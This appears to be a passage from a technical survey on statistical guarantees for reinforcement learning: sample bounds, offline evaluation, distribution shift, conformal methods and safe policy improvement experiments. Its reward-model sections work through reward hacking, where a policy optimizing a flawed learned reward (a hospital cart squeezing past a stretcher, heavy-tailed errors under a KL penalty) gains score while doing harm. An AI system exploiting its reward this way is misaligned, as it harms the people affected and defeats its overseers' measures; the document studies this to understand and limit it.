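Many environments are also easier than the lock. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the lower limit has H² instead of H³, which reduces it from 10¹¹ to 10⁹. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) presents an algorithm whose data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, but the requirement also includes a term of S²A, which is 10¹³ for a million states. Zhang and colleagues note that algorithms often do far better in practice than in the worst case, and prove tighter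 bounds for favourable environments. If the example is nearly deterministic, their bound implies about 10¹⁰ runs.

Reducing the number of runs much further requires some structure that lets the agent learn about many states at once. The most studied assumption is that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. For this case Steier reports a bound of d³H⁴/ε² runs, which does not depend on S. In the example, this bound is lower than the general one only for 46 features or fewer. With 100 features it is 10¹² runs, ten times as many as without the assumption. The linear bound is more useful in larger problems. With 50 yes-or-no facts, S is about 10¹⁵ and the general formula gives 10²⁰ runs, while the linear one with 100 features still gives 10¹².

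A weaker assumption is that such features exist but are unknown, so the agent has to learn them too. Theorists call such an environment low-rank, and their bounds grow polynomially with the rank r, the number of hidden features. When the assumption holds only approximately, algorithms that run in a reasonable time need further assumptions.

Checking either kind of structure is difficult. Steier warns that features taken from an arbitrary deep network break the linear assumption and give misleading confidence. He recommends fitting values on data from a random policy and examining the Bellman residuals, the differences between a state's estimated value and the sum of the reward and the next state's estimated value. If the residuals on held-out data grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate. But a random policy rarely reaches the states that a skilled policy visits, so small residuals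 do not show that the features are adequate there.

### Errors that multiply along the horizon

Testing a finished policy takes few runs, but a hospital may refuse to run it and ask for an evaluation from its logs instead. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that with linear features such an evaluation can fail over many steps, even when the data are varied. In ordinary prediction, by contrast, a linear model fitted on varied data also works on new cases.

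The assumptions make estimation easier. The value of every action under every policy is an exactly linear function of d known features, and the data cover all directions of feature space as evenly as possible. Yet in some environments, any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error, where H is the number of steps. With 20 features and ten steps, that is about 10¹⁰ samples.

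The example uses a small environment with ten steps and two actions. Each step has ten ordinary states and one special state. The log contains only ordinary states, while the policy visits only special states. The special state's features are the sum of the ten ordinary states' features for the first action, divided by √10. Since the ordinary states all have the same value, the special state's value is √10, or about 3.2, times as large.

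An evaluator works backwards from the last step, where each ordinary state gives a reward of 1 or −1, with an average of either zero or 0.00001. From these rewards it estimates the value of the last special state. One step earlier, the first action leads from every ordinary state to that special state, so the estimates for all ten ordinary states contain the same error. The next special state's estimate adds these ten equal errors and divides by √10, which makes the error 3.2 times as large. The error grows by the same factor at each step back to the start. The value at the start is 1 if the average reward at the end is 0.00001, and 0 if that average is zero. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator must detect a difference of 0.00001 in a noisy reward, which takes about 10¹⁰ samples.

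The least-squares estimate is unbiased in this example, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon. Importance weighting does not need the linear model, but its variance can also grow exponentially when the two policies differ a lot. If the hospital were willing to run the policy, a single run would be enough to determine its value, because rewards in the special states do not vary. Wang and colleagues also extend the result to choosing policies. An agent that can either take a sure reward of 0.5 or enter this environment cannot choose well without solving the evaluation problem.

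The log covers all the features but none of the states that the policy visits. State coverage is usually measured by the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of the probability that the policy reaches a state-action pair to the probability of that pair in the data. Here it is infinite. In general, it depends on the environment as well as on the policies. Suppose the logging policy takes the right action 90 percent of the time and the new policy always does. If mistakes do not affect later states, the coefficient is 1.1. If every mistake leads to a permanently different state, it is 2.9 after ten steps and about 38,000 after a hundred.

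Much better guarantees are available when the coefficient is small. However, Steier notes that the coefficient is usually defined in terms of the optimal policy, which is unknown, so nobody can compute it from the data. Practitioners have to use approximations.

Wang and colleagues give a condition that suits linear features better. It compares the features in the data at step h with the features reached at that step by following the policy for one step from the data. Let C_h be the largest ratio, over all directions, of the mean square of the features reached by the policy to that of the features in the data. The squared error of the estimate is then at most proportional to the product of all the C_h divided by the square root of the number of samples, so the number of samples needed grows with the square of the product. Over a hundred steps, this multiplies the number of samples needed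 by about 7 if every C_h is 1.01, and by 190 million if every C_h is 1.1. In the example with special states, C_h is about 10.

Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that the number of samples needed can still be exponential under this condition, since each C_h can be as large as d. For endless tasks with discount factor γ and dγ² above 1, they construct environments where the number of samples needed is exponential in dγ², even when the data cover the features as evenly as possible. If coverage in the weakest direction falls to γ² times that ideal, which is 81 percent for γ = 0.9, even infinite data may not be enough. In that construction, the data omit the only states whose rewards could reveal the policy's value, although other states have features pointing in the same directions.

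They also prove a positive result for the case where a single factor C, below 1/γ², limits the shift at every step. Each step's discount then more than offsets the growth in error, and a standard least-squares method needs a number of samples proportional to d²/ε⁴, up to logarithms and constants that depend on γ and C. The limit on C is 1.23 at γ = 0.9 and 1.02 at γ = 0.99, so with long horizons the theorem covers only policies that stay very close to the data.

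Another way to avoid this problem is to assume completeness, which means that for any linear value function at the next step, the expected reward plus next value is also linear in the features. The special-state environment violates this even though its true values are linear. Under completeness and good feature coverage, a polynomial number of samples is enough. But the assumption must hold for all linear functions, not only the correct one, and adding a feature can break it because the new feature's expected next value must also be linear in the features. Steier writes that one can rarely verify completeness in advance.

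### Optimizing a learned reward

The theorems above assume that the recorded rewards are correct. Developers often have no formula for the reward, so they train a reward model to predict people's judgements and then train a policy to score highly on it. Fluri and colleagues showed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 that a sufficiently low expected error of the reward model guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions allow high regret.

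A one-step example shows how a reward model with a small error can still lead to a large regret. A cart meets a stretcher and can wait (true reward 0.5), follow it slowly (0.8) or squeeze past (0). People have judged many recorded encounters, of which 50 percent show waiting, 49.99 percent following and 0.01 percent squeezing past. The reward model is right about waiting and following but gives squeezing past a reward of 1. Its mean error on the data is 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 further encounters has a 90 percent chance of missing the mistake. A policy that maximises the learned reward always squeezes past, with a regret of 0.8.

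If the mean absolute error is e, the error for an action with probability p in the data is at most e/p. The policy can overrate the action it chooses and underrate the best one, so its regret is at most 2e/p, where p is the probability of the rarest action. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in the example, the mean error would have to be below 0.000005, a twentieth of its actual value. This is a simple case of the positive result, and it shows that what counts as a "sufficiently low" error depends on the rarest action. The negative result follows because, for any e, an action can have a probability of e or less, and the model can then misjudge it completely without exceeding the permitted error. Over many steps, the concentrability coefficient replaces 1/p. If it is C for some policy, the learned reward misstates that policy's return by at most C·H·e.

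Developers commonly try to prevent this by subtracting a penalty from the learned reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each action's original probability by e^(learned reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the original policy takes each action as often as it appears in the data, the results for the cart are as follows.

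| Penalty λ | Probability of squeezing past | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.01% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.14% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 1.1% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 81% | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A moderate penalty works well here, and a weak one barely helps. The learned reward increases with every row of the table, so a developer who watches only that number gets no warning. Whenever learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty guarantees that neither the probability of any action nor the mean error grows by more than a factor of e^(1/λ). But this factor is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at λ = 0.02, so the guarantee is vacuous for most penalties weak enough to let the policy improve.

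Better training methods cannot remove the problem entirely. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret when no reward function available to the model is exactly right. The proof relies on situation-action pairs whose total probability in the data is 1/(2C), where C is a coverage constant. For C = 5,000, this is one case in 10,000, as in the stretcher example.

The mismatch can also arise without rare actions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward model trained on comparisons that reflect both a state's immediate reward and what the state leads to. Suppose the first state gives no reward and each attempt to leave it succeeds with probability 0.1, the second gives a reward of −1 per step, and the third gives 10 and leads back to the first. The best policy keeps moving and averages a reward of 0.75 per step. The reward model that fits the comparisons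 best gives the second state a high reward because it leads to the third. A policy that maximises this learned reward stays in the second state, where the true reward is −1 at every step. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the model already fits them as well as possible.

One way to address these results is to limit how far optimization can move from the data. In best-of-N sampling, the original policy proposes N responses and the system uses the one with the highest learned reward. No response becomes more than N times as likely as before, so the mean error grows at most N-fold. With N = 16 the cart squeezes past in 0.16 percent of encounters, and with N = 10,000 in 63 percent. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives regret bounds for this method. The bounds require a tilted average of the reward model's squared error under the original policy to be finite.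 This average equals the mean squared error when the tilt is zero and increases with the tilt.

Another approach is to reduce the reward model's error on the behaviour the new policy produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to training examples that the new policy is likely to produce, and extends the usual error bound to this weighted training. But if no judged encounter shows a cart squeezing past, there is no such example to weight more heavily. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead collects new judgements by asking people to compare the optimized policy's behaviour with a reference policy's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret then stays within the same bounds as for earlier preference-learning algorithms, up to constants. The proof assumes, among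 other things, that the reward is linear in known features.

A few comparisons would expose the cart's mistake, but someone would first have to let the cart squeeze past a stretcher or simulate this convincingly. A bound on total regret permits such trials, and any harm they cause without a simulator is real.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the stretcher example, the learned reward could be wrong by at most 1. If errors have no upper limit, the probability of very large errors matters as well as the average error. A distribution has a light upper tail if the probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−st) with s > 0, and a heavy one if it falls more slowly than every such exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed. A variable that exceeds t with probability 1/t² for large t has a heavy tail and infinite variance.

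Suppose the score of each response is its true usefulness plus an independent error, and a system selects the response with the highest score. If both parts have a standard normal distribution, a high score is half usefulness and half error on average. The selected response is therefore more useful than a typical one, and its usefulness grows with the number of candidates. If the error instead has a heavy tail, the highest score almost always belongs to the response with the largest error. The heavy-tailed case in the table is Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance.

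| Candidates | Winner's average usefulness, normal error | Winner's average usefulness, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

A random response has an average usefulness of zero, so with heavy-tailed errors more selection eventually achieves nothing. This can happen even when the errors have finite variance. With five degrees of freedom, for example, the winner among a million candidates has a usefulness of only about 0.2.

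*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a corresponding result for training with a KL penalty. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the original model. If the error is light-tailed, the best policies become arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it.

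For the heavy-tailed half, we can take the error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² and build a policy that behaves like the original 99.9 percent of the time. In the remaining 0.1 percent, it draws from the original policy's responses with an error above 10¹². The original policy produces such responses with probability 10⁻²⁴, so the KL divergence is at most 0.001 × ln(10²⁴), or about 0.055. The average score rises by about two billion, while usefulness does not change because it is independent of the error. As the threshold rises, the score grows much faster than the logarithm in the divergence, so no value of λ is large enough to stop it.

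With a light tail, the divergence does limit the gain from errors. For any positive s, the average error under the new policy is at most

(KL divergence + ln E[e^(s × error)]) / s,

where E is the average under the original policy. The right-hand side is finite for some s only if the tail is light. For a standard normal error and a divergence of 0.055, the best s gives a limit of 0.33, against two billion in the heavy-tailed case.

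A light-tailed error is not enough for usefulness to grow without limit. The original policy must be able to produce responses above any given level of usefulness, however rarely. The outcome also depends on how the error varies with usefulness. For example, if usefulness is normally distributed and the error is always minus twice the usefulness, the error is light-tailed, but the score equals minus the usefulness, so less useful responses score higher.

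Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimization method to measure the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so the catastrophic case may not describe the models they examined. But they add that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications and that future sources of reward could have them. A search also cannot exclude a rarer and larger error that it did not reach.

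Developers can rule out heavy tails by confining the learned reward to a fixed range, provided the true reward is also bounded. But the learned reward can still rank actions wrongly within that range. In the stretcher example, the learned rewards all lay between 0 and 1, and the policy that maximised them still squeezed past every time.

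## Theorems for environments that change

The policy in the stretcher example fails in an unchanging hospital. Changes in the hospital can make even a correctly computed certificate false, as happens with the cart's certificate during visiting hours. Several theorems extend guarantees to changing conditions, and most of them replace the assumption of a fixed distribution with an assumption about how the distribution changes.

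### What can change

The mildest case is covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it as a change in how often each input occurs, while the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. Its example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. For the cart, the corridor might get busier while a busy stretch stays as dangerous as before.

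The link between inputs and outcomes can also change. If visitors react more slowly than staff, a risk score that used to mean a 1 percent chance of harm may now mean 3 percent. When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state leads to different next states. For example, a newly polished floor lengthens the cart's braking distance, which also affects which states the cart reaches later in the run.

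*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change: the starting states, the way the agent observes a state, the implementation of the policy, the dynamics and the rewards. The implementation changes, for example, when an engineer stores the network at lower numerical precision and it then picks different actions. Wibowo and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as a shift, because the environment still follows the same rules. But a retrained policy visits different states, so a certificate for the old policy doesn't cover it. The agent can also change the environment. For example, nurses may start to block the cart's way if it keeps brushing past them.

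More old data do not help with any of these changes. Suppose the violation rate was 2 percent in the log and is now 4 percent. The 95 percent normal intervals are then typically

100 old runs: 2.0 ± 2.7 percentage points, which includes 4,

10,000 old runs: 2.0 ± 0.27 percentage points, which excludes 4.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, but the 2-point difference between the old and new rates stays the same. With enough old data, the interval almost certainly excludes the new rate.

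### Reweighting old cases

Under covariate shift, the old cases are still informative but occur in the wrong proportions. The evaluator can correct this by giving each case x the weight

w(x) = (probability density of x now) / (probability density of x in the data)

and averaging weight × loss. This works like an importance weight, with the probabilities of situations in place of those of actions.

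Suppose 900 of the hospital's 1,000 runs were in quiet corridors and had 9 violations, and the other 100 were in busy corridors and had 11. The overall violation rate is 2 percent. If half of all runs are now in busy corridors, each quiet-corridor run gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each busy-corridor run gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted violation rate is (9 × 0.56 + 11 × 5)/1,000, or 6 percent.

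The same weights correct conformal calibration. The rank argument relied on the new case being equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. After a covariate shift, those probabilities are proportional to the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues named this property weighted exchangeability in 2019, and *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) uses it in its proofs. The hospital therefore sets the threshold so that the cases below it, counting the new one, carry at most 5 percent of the total weight.

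Reweighting reduces precision. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is a common measure of how much precision remains. Here it is 360, so the 1,000 runs give about as precise an estimate as 360 runs under the new conditions would. If busy corridors never appeared in the log, reweighting could not correct for the missing data.

The evaluator also has to know the density ratio. If the hospital expects 30 percent of runs to be busy when the true share is 50 percent, the weighted rate is 4 percent instead of 6. The share of busy runs is easy to count, but for a policy that works from camera images, the ratio compares the densities of whole images, which are much harder to estimate. If the link between inputs and outcomes has also changed, the weighted rate will be wrong even with the correct ratio.

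### Adding a penalty for the shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not need to know the direction of the change. They give each old case a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and usually give recent cases more. With a permitted error rate of α, they prove

error rate ≤ α + (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the data as they are and the data with the new case and case i swapped. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases.

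The proof is close to the original rank argument. A case is strange if its score lies beyond the weighted threshold, which is set so that strange cases carry at most a share α of the weight. If swapping the new case with case i left the distribution unchanged, the new case would be no more likely to be strange than case i. Because the swap does change the distribution, the probability can be higher, but by at most dᵢ. Taking the weighted average over all cases gives the bound.

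Suppose the distribution drifts by at most ε = 0.0001 in total variation per run. With equal weights on 1,000 cases, the penalty is 10 percentage points. If each case instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one, the penalty is at most 2ε/(1 − 0.99), or 2 points. With these weights, the bound is still weak just after an abrupt change. The penalty k runs after the change is at most 0.99^k, which is 37 points after 100 runs and 0.7 points after 500.

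Barber and colleagues point out that the penalty is added to α, so it matters most for strict targets. A penalty of 2 percentage points raises a 10 percent limit to 12 percent, but raises a 0.1 percent limit to 2.1 percent, which is 21 times as high. They also show that the distances can be measured on the scores instead of the raw data. If the hospital repaints its walls and the risk score ignores colour, the images change a great deal but the penalty stays at zero. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on this bound to control risk without exchangeability.

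The hospital can choose sensible weights by assuming only that conditions drift gradually, but it needs a numerical limit on ε to get a certificate from the theorem.

A simpler bound of the same kind comes from Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*:

violation probability ≤ baseline rate + L × size of the shift.

The size of the shift is the distance between two "contexts", numerical descriptions of current conditions that a network learns from recent transitions. L measures how strongly the violation probability depends on that distance. With a baseline rate of 2 percent, an L of 0.05 and a shift of 0.4, the bound is 4 percent. But L depends on the policy and on the units of the learned descriptions. The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that a finite L exists without showing how to find it. The proposed algorithm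 does not use L. It takes a quantile of the sizes of past shifts after which the agent soon returned to a low violation rate, and restricts the agent's actions when a forecast shift is larger than that quantile. This is a reasonable trigger for caution, but it doesn't bound the violation probability.

When a small change in dynamics can affect a whole run, penalties become very large. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, prove that a policy's expected return changes from one run to the next by at most

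γR_max ε_P / (1−γ)² + ε_R / (1−γ),

where R_max limits the size of a reward, ε_P limits the total change in the next-state probabilities for any state and action, and ε_R limits the change in the average reward. If γ is 0.99, R_max is 1 and both limits are 0.001, the bound is 10 per run. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so after 20 runs the bound is vacuous. Chandak and colleagues construct an environment where the return changes by exactly this much, so nobody can tighten the bound without further assumptions.

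### Forecasting the trend

Chandak and colleagues therefore make an assumption about performance instead of the environment. They assume that each policy's expected return follows a smooth curve over time, made from a fixed set of known functions such as waves of different lengths, plus independent noise. The evaluator can then fit the curve to past runs and extend it:

forecast for run k + h = φ(k + h) × (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY.

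Here k is the number of past runs, h is how far ahead the forecast reaches, φ lists the values of the known functions at a given run, Φ stacks these lists for all past runs, and Y contains the estimated past returns. For a policy that was not in use, the estimates in Y come from importance weighting.

A trend can reverse a comparison between two policies. Suppose the estimated returns of a new policy over five months are 9.6, 9.5, 9.4, 9.3 and 9.2, while the baseline stays at 9.3. The new policy has the higher average, 9.4, so a test that assumes fixed conditions would favour it. But a straight line through its results gives 9.1 for the sixth month, which is below the baseline.

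Forecasts are less precise than averages. With a straight line fitted to 100 runs, the standard error of the forecast for the next run is twice that of an average, and for a forecast 100 runs ahead it is more than five times as large. Chandak and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a wild bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of the deviations from the fitted curve and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and sets the interval from the spread of the scaled forecast errors. Their algorithm, SPIN, uses separate data to search for a new policy and to test it, and deploys the policy only if the lower bound on its forecast return exceeds the upper bound on the baseline's.

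The theorem guarantees that the interval's coverage approaches the stated probability as the number of past runs grows, but it gives no guarantee for any finite number of runs. It requires that the old policies gave every action some minimum probability, that the chosen functions can describe the trend, and that performance never jumps. A damaged wheel or a new sensor would violate the last condition. Goodness-of-fit tests can detect a poor fit to past data, but not that a trend is about to end.

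Slow drift can be more dangerous than fast drift. In a simulated recommender system, an algorithm that ignored drift deployed a policy worse than the baseline 20 percent of the time at the slowest nonzero speed and 12 percent at the fastest. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast drift makes the data so variable that the algorithm usually can't reach the statistical confidence required to replace the baseline. SPIN deployed a worse policy 5 to 7 percent of the time, against a target of 5 percent.

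### When the agent causes the change

SPIN assumes that past actions do not affect the drift. Suppose the hospital uses its log to forecast how a faster policy would perform, and the estimates stay at 9.51 for a year. During that year the cart drove slowly, and people trusted it. If the faster policy made people wary, so that they blocked the cart more each month, the policy's return would fall, and the hospital could not forecast this from trends in the log.

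*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) addresses such "active" changes, "passive" changes that happen whatever the agent does, and hybrids of the two. In its example, the data come from a robot that was running. An evaluator can use them to estimate how well walking would have worked on each occasion, but these estimates show how walking performance changes when the robot runs. To forecast walking performance, the evaluator needs to know how it changes when the robot walks. The method therefore reweights the data twice, once to estimate the return of the policy being evaluated on each past occasion and once to estimate how that return would have changed if the policy had been in use.

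This works only if the log contains actions like the new policy's and actions keep affecting the environment in the same way. For example, nurses might tolerate ten fast passes but lose patience at the eleventh, and if the logging policy never made more than ten, the log would contain no evidence of this.

### Adjusting after each error

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) makes no assumption about how the environment changes, but it requires the operator to find out after each prediction whether it was right.

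Take the conformal margin that the cart's software puts around its estimate of the distance to a person, with a permitted error rate α of 10 percent. In round t the margin is wide enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ of the recorded estimation errors, and the software then updates the working level αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With η = 0.05, an error lowers the level by 0.045 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.005.

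| Round | Working level | Share of recorded errors the margin covers | Outcome | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | correct | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | error | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | error | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | correct | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98% | error | −0.025 |
| 6 | −0.025 | unlimited margin | correct | −0.020 |

A negative level means an unlimited margin, so the cart must treat every distance as possible and stop. It stands still from round 6 to round 10 while the level rises back to zero.

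The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T rounds,

number of errors = αT + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁ at t = T) / η.

The level never falls below −η, because no error can occur once it is negative. The number of errors is therefore at most αT + α₁/η + 1, which is 0.1T + 3 in the example. This bound holds with no failure probability for every sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. Gibbs and Candès prove a two-sided version, which puts the observed error rate within 1.9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 rounds. With their step size of 0.005, the margin fluctuates less, but there can be up to 21 more errors than the target rate allows, instead of 3.

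However, this theorem bounds the long-run frequency of errors, not the probability that the next prediction is wrong. A rule that ignored all data and used an unlimited margin in nine rounds out of ten, then no margin in the tenth, would also have a long-run error rate of at most about 10 percent, but its prediction in every tenth round would almost always be wrong. Adaptive conformal inference is more sensible than this rule, but the long-run bound does not distinguish between them.

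The difference matters when an error cannot be undone. If each error in the table were a collision with a patient, the stops in rounds 6 to 10 would bring the average back towards 10 percent without undoing the collisions in rounds 2, 3 and 5. Even with a target of zero, the same starting level and step size would allow up to three errors, and after the third the cart would never move again. The method suits frequent errors that do little harm, such as a wrong estimate of a delivery time.

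Gibbs and Candès also bound the error probability in single rounds, for an environment that switches between hidden states according to fixed probabilities and has settled into a steady pattern. If the ideal working level moves by 0.0001 per round on average and the error probability changes one for one with the level, the best step size is about 0.014. With that step size, the root-mean-square gap between the error probability and its target is at most about 12 percentage points. This limit is loose for a 10 percent target, even though the drift is very slow.

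### How much history to use

When conditions drift, the evaluator has to decide how far back to look. Recent runs took place under conditions similar to the present ones but are few, so estimates from them have high variance. Including older runs reduces the variance but adds bias.

Suppose the cart's violation rate has risen steadily from zero to 4 percent over the last 2,000 runs. The hospital estimates the current rate by averaging over a window of recent runs.

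| Runs in the window | Average estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. With all 2,000 runs and a typical 40 violations, the exact binomial upper bound at δ = 0.05 is 2.6 percent, which is below the real rate. With only the last 100 runs and 4 violations, the bound is 8.9 percent, which is valid but more than twice the real rate.

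If the rate moves by r per run and a single outcome has standard deviation s, a window of m runs has a bias of about rm/2 and a standard error of s/√m. The best window is about (2s²/r²)^(1/3) runs, or roughly 550 here. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the smallest achievable error doubles. Collecting a longer history doesn't lower that minimum, but more runs per day would. The hospital needs to know r to choose the window, and it would have to estimate r from the same drifting data.

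Gradually decaying weights involve the same trade-off. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that the variance can explode when the effective sample size is small. The weights used above, which shrink by a factor of 0.99 per run, give an effective sample size of about 200, however long the log is.

A certificate also has to hold for some time after the hospital issues it. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out that sliding windows and exponential discounting have a large bias when the target is far in the future. In the example, the rate will have risen to 6 percent in 1,000 runs, so a forecast that far ahead has a further bias of 2 percentage points, whatever the window.

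### Whether the past can limit future change

Past data cannot limit future change without an assumption about how the environment changes. Two hospitals could have identical logs up to today, but from tomorrow a new floor could make the cart skid on every run in the second hospital while conditions in the first stay the same. Any method that uses only the log gives both hospitals the same bound, so the bound is either false in the second hospital or vacuous in both. Chandak and colleagues make this point about returns, and Barber and colleagues make it about new cases that do not resemble the old ones.

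Past data can show that an assumed limit was too low. If the hospital claims that its violation rate never moves by more than 1 point a month and the log clearly shows a jump of 3 points, the claim is wrong. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a method could detect from a particular data set that its coverage gap may be large.

Some changes may not show up in the observations. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera mirrors the image. The agent sees "left" 70 percent of the time before and after, so a monitor that compares its starting observations finds no change. The fault can become visible once the agent moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

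The hospital could apply the conformal argument to the monthly changes in its violation rate. Suppose it has measured the last 12 changes. If those 12 and the next one are exchangeable, the next is larger than all the others with probability at most 1/13, or 7.7 percent. Lowering this bound to 1 percent takes 99 months of records. The rate itself may drift, as long as the sizes of its monthly changes are exchangeable. Opening a new wing would break that assumption if nothing like it happened in the months on record.

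## Experiments that test the bounds under fixed conditions

A hospital computes a bound once and never learns the true return. In a simulator, researchers can repeat the procedure thousands of times, from collecting the data to computing the bound, and compare each bound with the true return. This shows how often the bound is false and whether it is tight enough to use. It also matters whether the researchers ran the exact algorithm the theorem covers, because practical versions often drop a term or replace a constant. In the experiments below, conditions stay the same from when the data are collected to when they are used.

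### A boat above a waterfall

Scholl and colleagues used a task called Wet Chicken to test methods that keep a policy close to its baseline. A person paddles a small boat on a river, modeled as a grid of 25 positions, that ends in a waterfall. Each step earns a reward that grows, up to 4, as the boat nears the waterfall. A boat that goes over starts again at the opposite end of the river. The person has five actions (drift, paddle back at half or full strength, move left, move right), and turbulence makes their results random. With γ = 0.95, returns lie between 0 and 80. The best policy has an expected return of 43.1, and acting at random gives 20.7.

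In a first comparison, Scholl and colleagues tuned each algorithm for performance, and the resulting settings made the guarantees vacuous. SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever an action has fewer than N examples, ran with N = 7. At δ = 0.05, its theorem then allows a loss of about 4,300 points on an 80-point scale. Adv-Soft-SPIBB, which limits changes with an error budget, ran with a budget of 1 and δ = 1, so its theorem allows a loss of 800 points with a failure probability of 100 percent.

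Over 10,000 repetitions, the algorithms that restrict the policy still did far better in their worst 1 percent of runs than ordinary learning from the same data. The best SPIBB algorithm was a heuristic variant with no guarantee. It limits increases in the probability of poorly observed actions but not decreases. These results are good evidence for staying near the baseline, but they don't test the theorems.

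For a second test, they chose settings that make the bounds meaningful. The baseline policy steered for the middle of the river, took a random action 20 percent of the time, and had an expected return of 29.5. The permitted loss was 8 points, more than a quarter of that. For SPIBB, solving the bound for the number of examples gives

N = 32 V_max² ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) / ( ξ²(1−γ)² ),

where ξ is the permitted loss. With V_max = 20 and δ = 0.05, N is about 2.07 million visits to each state-action pair where the policy is to change. Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114, which corresponds to a V_max of 18.8, so they probably rounded V_max in the text. Their printed formula also omits the square on V_max and would give only about 103,000.

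The baseline takes each of its four non-preferred actions 4 percent of the time. Collecting 2.07 million examples of one such action would take about 52 million steps, even if the boat never left one position. With any realistic log, SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged, so Scholl and colleagues left it out of the test.

The experiments tested Adv-Soft-SPIBB with two error formulas, one from Hoeffding's inequality and one from the empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil. They also included DUIPI, an older algorithm that estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from that value. The table compares the guaranteed return with the average return over the worst 1 percent of 10,000 runs.

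| Steps in the log | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding: worst 1% | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Bernstein: worst 1% | Guarantee for both | DUIPI: worst 1% | DUIPI: guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
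| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Every bound held in all 10,000 runs, although the settings allowed up to 1 percent of the bounds, or 100, to be false. From this result, the exact binomial bound puts the real failure probability below 0.03 percent.

The error budget fixes the guarantee for Adv-Soft-SPIBB in advance, so more data does not raise it and only lets the policy change more within the budget. After a million steps, an average of 8,000 per state-action pair, even the worst runs beat the baseline by 2.6 or 5.9 points, but the theorem still only rules out losses greater than 8 points. The bound always lies below the baseline, so it can never guarantee an improvement.

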